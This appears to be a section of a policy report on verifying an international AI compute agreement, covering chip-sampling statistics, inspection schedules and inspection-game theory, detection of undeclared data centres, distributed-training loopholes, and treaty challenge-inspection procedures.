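
The sampling formula used earlier for network records also works for chips. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a chance of about 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, of discovering that at least one is missing, as long as the sample is a small part of the fleet.

But 1% of a fleet of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, while 1% of a fleet of a million is 10,000, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. It makes more sense to start with the number of missing chips that would matter. If that number were 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 29 chips in a fleet of 10,000, or about 3,000 in a fleet of a million, for the same 95% chance. For items that inspectors can count, the IAEA similarly bases its goal on the amount of material needed for a bomb.

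The 95% figure holds only if the inspector chooses the chips, the owner cannot predict the choice, and the owner cannot bring in chips from another site during the count. If a fake passes inspection half the time, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of finding a problem, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

Chips can also be missing for innocent reasons. At the replacement rate reported earlier, 0.45% a year, an honest owner who didn't update the list for a year would fail a 300-chip check about 74% of the time. The trigger should therefore be an unexplained absence, and owners should keep broken chips or proof of their disposal.

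The calculation covers only chips that the owner has declared.

### How often must inspectors visit?

Suppose inspectors visit a site at random times, on average four times a year, and a violation lasts 30 days. The chance that at least one visit takes place during the violation is 1 − exp(−4 × 30/365), or about 28%, so inspectors would miss about 72% of such violations.

Reliable records greatly reduce the number of visits needed. If a violation leaves records that inspectors can read for a year, any visit in that year can expose it. At an average of four visits per site a year, the chance of at least one visit is 1 − exp(−4), or about 98%. Without records, inspectors would need about 36 visits per site a year to have a 95% chance of arriving during a 30-day violation. For 1,000 sites, that would mean 36,000 visits a year instead of 4,000.

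These figures assume that visits are independent and that the owner gets no useful warning. With a day's notice, the owner may be able to stop a job and clear the chips' memory, but should not be able to rewrite a record undetected if the inspector already holds its hash. The 98% figure also assumes that inspectors recognise the violation whenever they read the records. If they recognise it only half the time, the probability falls to about 86%.

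Records help inspectors find out about a violation, but not necessarily in time to stop it. With random visits averaging four a year, the average wait for the next one is about 91 days, while 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines "critical time" as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation and still meet an agreement's objectives. If the critical time is 30 days from the start of the job, the chance of a visit within it is 28%, compared with 98% within a year.

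A larger site finishes the job sooner, so random visits are even less likely to interrupt it. With 100,000 H100s, the job takes 2.9 days, and four random visits a year have about a 3% chance of coinciding with it. To stop a job at a site this size before it ends, a rule would need to require advance notices or automatic measurements.

Inspectors can also trade the number of visits against their thoroughness. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) calculated expected detection times at two kinds of nuclear facility and found that a few thorough inspections could detect a violation as quickly, on average, as a larger number of less thorough ones. They wrote the study when the IAEA was starting to replace some scheduled inspections with unannounced ones.

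### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose an automatic check runs at 1,000 sites every week and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. That is 52,000 checks and about 52 false alarms a year. If one site is breaking the rules and the check detects it, about one alarm in 53 is real, or slightly less than 2%.

An inspector who treated every alarm as proof of cheating would therefore be wrong about 98% of the time. The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that the flagged site is the violator from 0.1% to almost 2%. Following up one alarm a week is also much less work than visiting all 1,000 sites.

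This calculation treats false alarms as independent and equally likely at every site. But a faulty software update could set off hundreds at once, and one badly installed meter could raise an alarm every week. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common cheating is. With ten violators, 10 of 62 alarms, or 16%, would be real.

If a weekly check had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the upper limit in the IAEA's planning, 1,000 sites would produce 2,600 false alarms a year. The IAEA reduces the number by investigating anomalies before it reaches a conclusion. If a follow-up check at the chip sites wrongly confirmed 1% of false alarms, 26 a year would remain. If the weekly check's false-alarm rate were 0.1%, as in the earlier example, about one would remain every two years. The follow-up would have to use different evidence, because rereading a broken meter would repeat the error.

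A wider margin also reduces false alarms, but it lets more violations through. Suppose the unexplained share of chip time at honest sites is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table shows the results for one week at a site with 10,000 chips.

| Margin before an alarm | False alarms at honest sites | Chance of detecting 500 misused chips | Chance of detecting 1,000 misused chips |
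|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% of capacity | 5% | 80% | More than 99% |
| 6.2% of capacity | 0.1% | 27% | 97% |

With the wider margin, an owner who misuses 500 chips has a good chance of going undetected in any one week. In a month those chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Averaging four weeks of readings would halve the error if the weekly errors were independent. Inspectors could then use a margin of 3.1%, keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, and detect the misuse of 500 chips 97% of the time, but they would have to wait a month.

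The real error could easily be larger than 2 points, because energy use is only a rough measure of how much computing took place. It may also not average out over time, since a meter that always reads 3% too low will still be 3% too low over a year. Inspectors would have to measure the errors at real sites before choosing a margin.

### When does the risk of detection deter a violation?

Inspectors may not need to catch every violation if the risk of detection stops people from trying. Suppose a violator gains G if undetected and loses L if caught, and the probability of detection is p. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. When p is greater than G/(G + L), this is negative and obeying the rule is better.

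If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a detection chance above 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, they need more than 25%, so even the 28% chance from four visits without records would be just enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than 90%.

Small penalties therefore deter violations only if detection is very likely. California can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident for up to $1 million. If a company expected to gain $10 million by hiding one incident and had nothing else to lose, the probability of detection would have to exceed 91% to deter it. In practice, the company might also lose customers or face other lawsuits, which would lower that figure.

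*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms-control treaties. The condition assumes that the violator knows p, cares only about the average result, and can express the gain and the loss in the same units. A government that believes its survival depends on a more powerful AI system may not consider any likely penalty large enough to deter it.

The formula also assumes that a violator loses the gain when caught. A developer that has copied its finished model to another country may keep the gain despite the penalty. Cheating is then unattractive only if pL is greater than G. If the penalty were three times the gain, deterrence would require a detection probability above 33% instead of 25%. A penalty smaller than the gain would not deter the developer even if detection were certain.

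A trigger's effect on behaviour also depends partly on the procedure that follows an alarm. If authorities punish only half the violations that inspectors find, and the other violators keep their gains, the detection rate needed to deter violations doubles. If the gain from a violation equals the loss from punishment, even perfect detection would then not be quite enough.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because investigations burden honest owners too. In Avenhaus's model, if an honest owner faces a false alarm with probability α and loses F when it happens, the detection probability must exceed (G + αF)/(G + L) to deter a violation. False alarms raise this threshold only slightly when they are rare and do little harm, but the increase could matter if each one shut a data centre for a week.

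### What inspection games add

The calculations so far treat the violator's timing as fixed, but a real violator would watch the inspectors and adapt. Researchers study this problem with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who may have a reason to break the rules. The field began with American studies of arms control in the 1960s. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in *Inspection games* that a statistician testing a machine can assume the machine does not manipulate the data, whereas an inspector has to expect a violator to do so.

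Officials and political scientists have often criticised these models for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that obeying is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. Krieger likewise defines safeguards as effective if obeying the rules is the state's best strategy. The IAEA compares its approach to airport security, where staff check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger.

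Avenhaus illustrates the method with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. If, for example, a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger saves nothing on average by travelling without a ticket once inspectors check 5% of trips. This is the deterrence formula again, with a gain of €3 and a loss of €57. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the model, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised and avoided the inspectors, so the checks were not truly random.

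### Why a violator should not know when the next visit is

A violator who can count visits has a similar advantage. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover. The violator sees each visit, and the inspector finds a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens.

If an inspector can make one visit in three months, and the penalty for a violation is as large as the gain, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 1/2. An early visit is less attractive because the violator sees it and knows the remaining months are safe. The best the inspector can achieve is a 25% chance of catching a violator who times the violation well. If the violator could not see the visits, the inspector could choose each month with equal probability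 and raise this to 33%.

Avenhaus finds a similar effect when the inspector wants to detect a violation as early as possible. In this model, inspectors make a thorough check at the end of the year and one extra visit before then, and they make no mistakes. If the owner can see the extra visit, the best date for it is the middle of the year, and the owner's best strategy is a violation that lasts half a year. If the owner can't see it, the inspector should choose a random date in roughly the first 63% of the year. This reduces the expected duration of a violation to about 134 days, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter the owner.

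For chips, an "unobservable" inspection could be a remote review of randomly chosen records. An on-site inspection is hard to hide from a data centre's owner, but the owner need not know which hours of its logs an inspector examines.

Inspectors should also avoid limiting themselves to a fixed number of visits. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector commits to a random schedule beforehand, the owner obeys as long as any visits remain, and may cheat after the last one. With the random visits assumed earlier, each day has the same chance of a visit regardless of earlier visits, so the owner never knows that a visit is the last. A site averaging four visits a year would receive none in about 2% of years and seven or more in about 11%. Across 1,000 sites, however, the yearly total would usually stay close to 4,000, which makes staffing manageable.

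Commitment also matters because inspectors who believe their threat has worked may be tempted to save money by not inspecting, and an owner who expects this will start to cheat. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are harmful and the inspector can choose not to inspect, no stable outcome exists in which the owner always obeys. Obeying becomes the owner's best choice if the inspector credibly announces in advance that it will inspect and how strictly. An AI inspectorate could publish its average number of visits and secure the budget for them while keeping the dates secret.

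Fixed triggers need random visits as a supplement because a violator can study the triggers and avoid them. An owner who knows that an alarm starts at 6.2% of capacity can try to misuse 4%. If the only check is a count every January, the owner can return the chips in December. Random visits have no threshold or known date to plan around. If a trigger catches a violation with probability t and independent visits catch it with probability v, together they catch it with probability 1 − (1 − t)(1 − v). A violator who finds a way around the trigger reduces t to zero, but the visits still catch the violation with probability v.

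Avenhaus reports that inspectors should concentrate their visits on the sites where cheating is most profitable, and that violators will concentrate there too. A cluster of 100,000 chips should therefore get more visits than a cluster of 1,000, but leaving the smaller one unchecked would make it the obvious place to cheat.

The exact results are sensitive to the assumptions. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) count 36 possible models of unannounced inspections, which differ in what each side can observe, whether inspectors make errors and whether detection has a deadline. They warn that many published models do not state such assumptions properly, which makes it hard for practitioners to know whether a model fits their problem.

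### What silence can reveal

If only the owner can report a trigger event, inspectors will almost never learn of a deliberate violation. Let r be the probability that an owner reports an event, and q the probability that an independent check reveals an unreported one. Inspectors learn of the event with probability r + (1 − r)q. If an honest owner reports 95% of chip moves and random visits reveal 28% of the rest, inspectors learn of about 96% of that owner's moves. A smuggler reports none, so inspectors learn of 28% of the smuggler's moves with random visits and none without them.

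Adding more events to the list, or shortening the deadline from two weeks to one day, changes nothing for this smuggler, because both changes affect only people who intend to report.

A duty to report can make an existing independent check more effective, because failing to report is itself a violation. If the gain from moving chips illegally equals the penalty, the owner obeys only when the chance of detection is above 50%. If concealment triples the total penalty, the threshold falls to 25%, so the visits that reveal 28% of secret moves are enough to deter the owner.

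An unreported move is also stronger evidence of smuggling when honest owners report reliably. Suppose that 1,000 owners each move chips once during a year, and that 10 of them are smugglers who never report. If the 990 honest owners report 95% of their moves, about 50 honest moves and 10 smugglers' moves go unreported. An unreported move that inspectors discover then has about a 17% chance of involving a smuggler, compared with 1% for moves in general. If honest owners reported 99.5% of their moves, the chance would be about 67%. Simple forms and reminders may therefore help expose smugglers as much as stricter penalties do, because fewer honest moves would go unreported.

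A regulator could go further and require every owner to state each month that no reportable event has occurred. Software could then detect owners who file nothing, and an owner hiding a violation would have to sign a false statement. That would make later punishment easier, but a signed statement is not evidence that no event occurred.

The independent check can be a meter that the inspector owns, a cloud company's bill, a random count of chips or a person with inside knowledge. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of rules. An employee who knows that chips left the building can report it when the owner does not, even if no seal was broken and every meter reading looks normal. An employee is also the most likely of these sources to reveal a building that the owner never declared, since inspectors have no meter there and no list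 of chips to count.

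## How large a computing facility could remain undeclared and undetected?

Outsiders would probably notice a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner did not try to hide it. If the owner did, public research cannot rule out an undetected site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one with 100,000 could do so in about three.

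The triggers discussed so far would not reveal either site, because they depend on seals, meters and chips that inspectors already know about. A careful cheat would have good reason to keep its declared sites fully compliant.

### Monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding chips outside those facilities. They compared eight proposals and found that these focus more on the first task than on the other two.

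Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the hardest problem. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored facility is doing, they can still have it shut down as a last resort, and new chips come from only a few factories. But a hidden site becomes harder to find as it gets smaller, because it looks more like an ordinary building and inspectors have more such buildings to check.

How large a hidden facility must be to matter depends on the limit being enforced. Among proposals that set a limit, outright bans on training start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the lower limit in 29 days but would need about 79 years to reach the higher one. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit could ignore such a site unless it worked with others. If better training methods later forced governments to lower the limit, the same site could become a serious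 gap in enforcement.

### How many chips have a known owner

Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to customers in China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

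The study calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. Both shares are consistent with the study's figures.

An upper limit of a million H100-equivalents is very high, since Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, has about 1.5 million. The limit is also uncertain, because it comes from subtracting one estimate from another. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. If the true world total were just 10% above 20.2 million, another 2 million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which one estimate cited by Epoch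 AI puts at more than 100,000 for 2024 alone. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' sales records could reduce these errors considerably.

Better sales records would not reveal chips hidden by a known owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. A company that openly owns 2 million chips could keep 50,000 of them in an undeclared building without changing the ownership figures. Knowing the owner still helps, because an inspector can ask that company to account for every chip it bought.

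### How many chips have a known location

At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's study, Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15% of global AI compute. By September 2026 it had located 44%, across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. On 3 December, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

The other 54% need not be hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly covers those that began operating in 2024 or later, and has studied the United States more thoroughly than other countries. Its progress shows that outsiders can locate close to half of the world's AI compute using mainly public information, and that the 15% figure was low partly because the search was unfinished.

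But the method works best on companies that are not hiding. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or a database, and then looks for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found several large buildings and recognised them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret data centre would not be announced, so inspectors might have to search a whole country instead of one county.

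### What satellites can see

A modern AI data centre usually has three visible features: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, coloured streaks over the cooling fans indicate that the fans were turning when the picture was taken.

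Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable, because a program that normally found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The strength of the result for larger sites depends on how many Clymer tested, which the paper does not give. A program that normally missed a quarter of large sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all if there were ten, and almost no chance if there were 100.

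Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 is based on this one analysis. They add that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. The figure could also be too optimistic for some designs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this design to become less practical as equipment produces more heat in less space.

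A national search would also produce false alarms. If a program examined 200,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 2,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and that the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

### How the signs fade as a site gets smaller

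A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat but can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the ordinary air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft provide sharper pictures, but these don't help much when the cooling equipment looks the same as that on other buildings.

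The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for each size of site, alongside the time a site of that size would need at 40% of peak speed. The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power demand | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide above that power | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
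| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | No separate estimate | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | About 8 years |

More efficient chips will change these figures. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and uses 824 MW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, 10 MW, the limit of what Clymer's program can detect, would power about 12,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the table suggests.

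Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. Data centres draw roughly the same power day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW customer, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. The United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre is one of millions of mid-sized customers. An owner that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

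### When the owner tries to hide the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if the owner hid them, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They call this range highly uncertain because few researchers have studied deliberate concealment. Nobody has reported finding a hidden site of this kind or shown that a thorough search would find one, so the range is a judgement about what the available methods might miss.

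A hidden site could be underground or look like an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that data centres on the seabed are a much less likely way to evade a treaty than either of these options. It also finds that the signs of an underwater site are strongest during construction and maintenance.

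Maintenance could help expose sites on land as well. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Some interruptions don't need a technician, but a large training run is hard to operate without people and spare parts regularly arriving at the building.

Even if a facility is built before an agreement begins, inspectors can look for its construction in older satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites frequently take pictures that are free to use. These are too coarse to show cooling fans but clear enough to show cleared land and new buildings. As with the network logs described earlier, inspectors can wait to examine the pictures until a site looks suspicious. If an informant reports a building in 2028, inspectors could check when construction began and what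 stood there before.

Chips might also be hidden inside a declared data centre. An inspector could count every chip in the rooms on the floor plan and still miss a room that was left off it. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a facility's plans with the actual building. Checking a declared building is much easier than searching a country, since the inspectors already have the address and a reason to be there.

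### Signs that could lead to an inspection

The trigger for inspecting an undeclared site has to come from outside it. For each of the four main sources, an agreement could define the sign in advance:

| Source | Possible trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data-centre cooling at an address that is not on the register | Small or disguised sites look ordinary |
| Electricity records | A steady demand above 5 MW with no declared explanation | Utilities must cooperate, and the owner may generate its own power |
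| Sales and customs records | Chips or cooling equipment that never reach a declared site | Goods change hands several times before anyone installs them |
| Informants | A specific account of an undeclared site | A small site has few insiders, and some tips are false |

An infrared camera could help show that an unexplained building is in use. Scher and Thiergart explain that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. Sensors on the ground can detect vibration from underground cooling equipment, but they have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

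Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal where these went. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes using customs data in the same way. A country's AI services might also point to undeclared computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes estimating Chinese compute either by counting every chip that China has obtained or by calculating how much its models need. If a country's models needed far more computing power than its declared chips could supply, inspectors would have reason to ask where the rest came from.

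Combining the sources narrows the search considerably. Suppose electricity records show 400 sites in a country with a steady demand above 5 MW. Of these, 250 are on the register as declared data centres, and public records list another 110 as factories or mines. Satellite images show data-centre cooling at six of the remaining 40. Inspectors could start by asking about those six instead of visiting all 400 sites. But a well-disguised data centre might be among the other 34, or among the 110 listed as factories or mines.

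Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent, because a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. An owner with enough money could disguise both, so the combined chance of detection may be lower than independence implies. A treaty could make disguise riskier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends commitments, like those in the START nuclear treaties, not to interfere with each other's satellites or similar observation. If the commitment also prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites, inspectors who found a disguised building would have evidence of a violation before they knew what was inside.

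Detection by informants depends less on what the building looks like, but a smaller site is also less likely to be reported because fewer people know about it. If 50 people know about a site and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. With five people, it is about 10%. People who work for a security service may be much less likely to talk than this example assumes, and one person's silence may encourage another's.

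### Tracking chips from the factory

The best remedy is to stop new chips from reaching hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse transfers outside this system, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

This is feasible because few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC dominates the packaging that joins a leading AI chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex to hide, but a data centre needs far less specialised equipment.

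Factory tracking also provides a clear trigger. Each chip would have a serial number and a deadline for arriving at a registered site, and inspectors would investigate if it missed that deadline. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers may deliver chips to server assemblers first, so the deadline would have to allow for assembly as well as unpacking delays. This system could have flagged many of the smuggled chips described earlier before anyone had to search for them.

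If tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Suppose there were 20 million H100-equivalents at that point, and inspectors could not find one million of them. If the world's stock doubled every year, the missing chips would fall from 5% of the total to 0.6% in three years. But they could still perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours, and better training methods would let their owner do more with that computation over time.

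An agreement therefore needs a good initial count of chips, and the untracked stock is likely to grow the longer governments wait. Epoch AI notes that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of all those sold so far.

Rival governments would also have to trust each other's tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Inspectors with access only to the factories that supply Nvidia would miss Huawei's chips. A government could also take some of its own country's output before anyone recorded the serial numbers.

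### Training across many small sites

Owners can also use distributed training to evade triggers based on the size of a site. Each group of chips works on a different part of the training data, and the groups exchange corrections over the internet. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work on the same job. But an inspector who found a single group of 16 chips would have trouble proving that it belonged to a larger network.

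MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem that uses published experiments to predict how well distributed training would work at larger scales than anyone has tried. In response to the results, MIRI added a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster, so owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

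The memory limit matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 is available with the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. An owner could keep 50 A100s at one site under the speed limit alone, but the memory limit reduces that to 16. MIRI estimates that adding the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as today's leading ones, and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

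A secret network for such a model would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the network would stay secret. The argument is much weaker for smaller training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If slow connections between sites caused no losses, five such sites could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in that time, and 50 could reach 10^25. Real losses would increase the number of sites needed, but a network of a few hundred sites would still have far fewer technicians who might report it.

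Inspectors would therefore need triggers based on connections as well as size. The draft treaty treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Distributed training can use slower links, so inspectors would also have to look for regular exchanges of data between unregistered sites. According to MIRI, inspecting one site might reveal the rest of the network, although the owner could make the connections hard to trace.

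Production tracking avoids part of this problem because it follows chips instead of buildings. Fifty sites with 16 H100s each would need 800 chips, which would be unaccounted for wherever the owner put them. But 800 chips are only 0.004% of a world stock of 20 million, so inspectors would need extremely accurate records to notice they were missing.

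## Who can order an inspection, and what happens after an alarm?

When satellite images or an informant point to an undeclared building, someone must still have the authority to order an inspection. An agreement can let one state trigger an inspection by accusing another, let an inspectorate order one on its own judgement, or require one automatically when a measurement passes a limit. IAEA special inspections depend on the inspectorate's judgement, and the agency has rarely used them. There is more experience with inspections requested by a state, which come from arms-control treaties.

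### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not the accused state has declared it. The accused state has no right to refuse. An Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country. The state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

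There is no public record of any member demanding such an inspection, even in Syria, where the grounds for suspicion were strong. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that in April 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks in 2017. By the time of the attacks, Syria had formally renounced chemical weapons and its declared stockpile no longer existed, so it had either left some sarin out of its declaration or started producing it again.

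In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed several sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions one of the targets. Inspectors might have settled the doubts about that target before the coalition bombed it. But a government that makes a formal accusation may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing.

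### New START's notifications and visits

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each country make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear bases and related sites. Neither had to give a reason, so they could inspect without making an accusation. Each country also had to notify the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a missile or bomber. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the US State Department.

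Each side used notifications to tell the other what had changed, and the possibility of a visit made it risky to send a false one. The same arrangement could apply to the operator in the earlier example who moved 2,000 chips to a second site. The other country could use one of its visits to count the chips, without having to claim that anything was wrong.

A quota like New START's does not help with a hidden building, because the treaty allowed visits only to sites on an agreed list. The visits also depended on continued cooperation. Both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

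### Alarms without inspections under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty combines a permanent monitoring network with on-site inspections that happen only if a member state requests them. The network is designed to detect the vibrations, sounds and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. If it detected a suspicious event, any member could request an inspection. A council of 51 states would then have 96 hours to decide. Approval would require at least 30 votes, and inspectors would arrive within six days of the request.

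This procedure is not yet available because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network is already running and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but no member could request an inspection after any of them.

The voting rules matter as much as the deadlines. A chemical-weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it, while a test-ban inspection needs a majority in favour. A country with many allies could therefore block a test-ban inspection more easily.

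| Procedure | Who can start an inspection | What could stop it | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | A three-quarters vote against it, or refusal in breach of the treaty | In force, with no known use |
| New START | Either side, up to 18 times a year | Refusal by the host | Expired |
| Test-ban treaty | Any member state | Fewer than 30 votes in favour, or refusal | Not in force |
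| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | Refusal by the state | In force, rarely used |

### What 99 treaty mechanisms suggest for AI

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. It compares treaties in which states inspect each other with those that assign inspections to an international organisation. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

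In treaties between two countries, 95% of the mechanisms used inspectors from the countries themselves. In treaties with many members, 47.4% used an organisation's inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that a neutral organisation's findings are harder for a state to dismiss as political. Organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did.

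From this they conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use, and measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would also routinely visit the largest facilities.

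Their most original proposal is that an anomaly in computing should automatically start a challenge inspection. They argue that states tend not to demand inspections when a violator has a powerful ally, so verification cannot depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. For example, if a country's power data indicated far more computing than its declared sites could explain, the inspectorate would start an inspection without waiting for a complaint.

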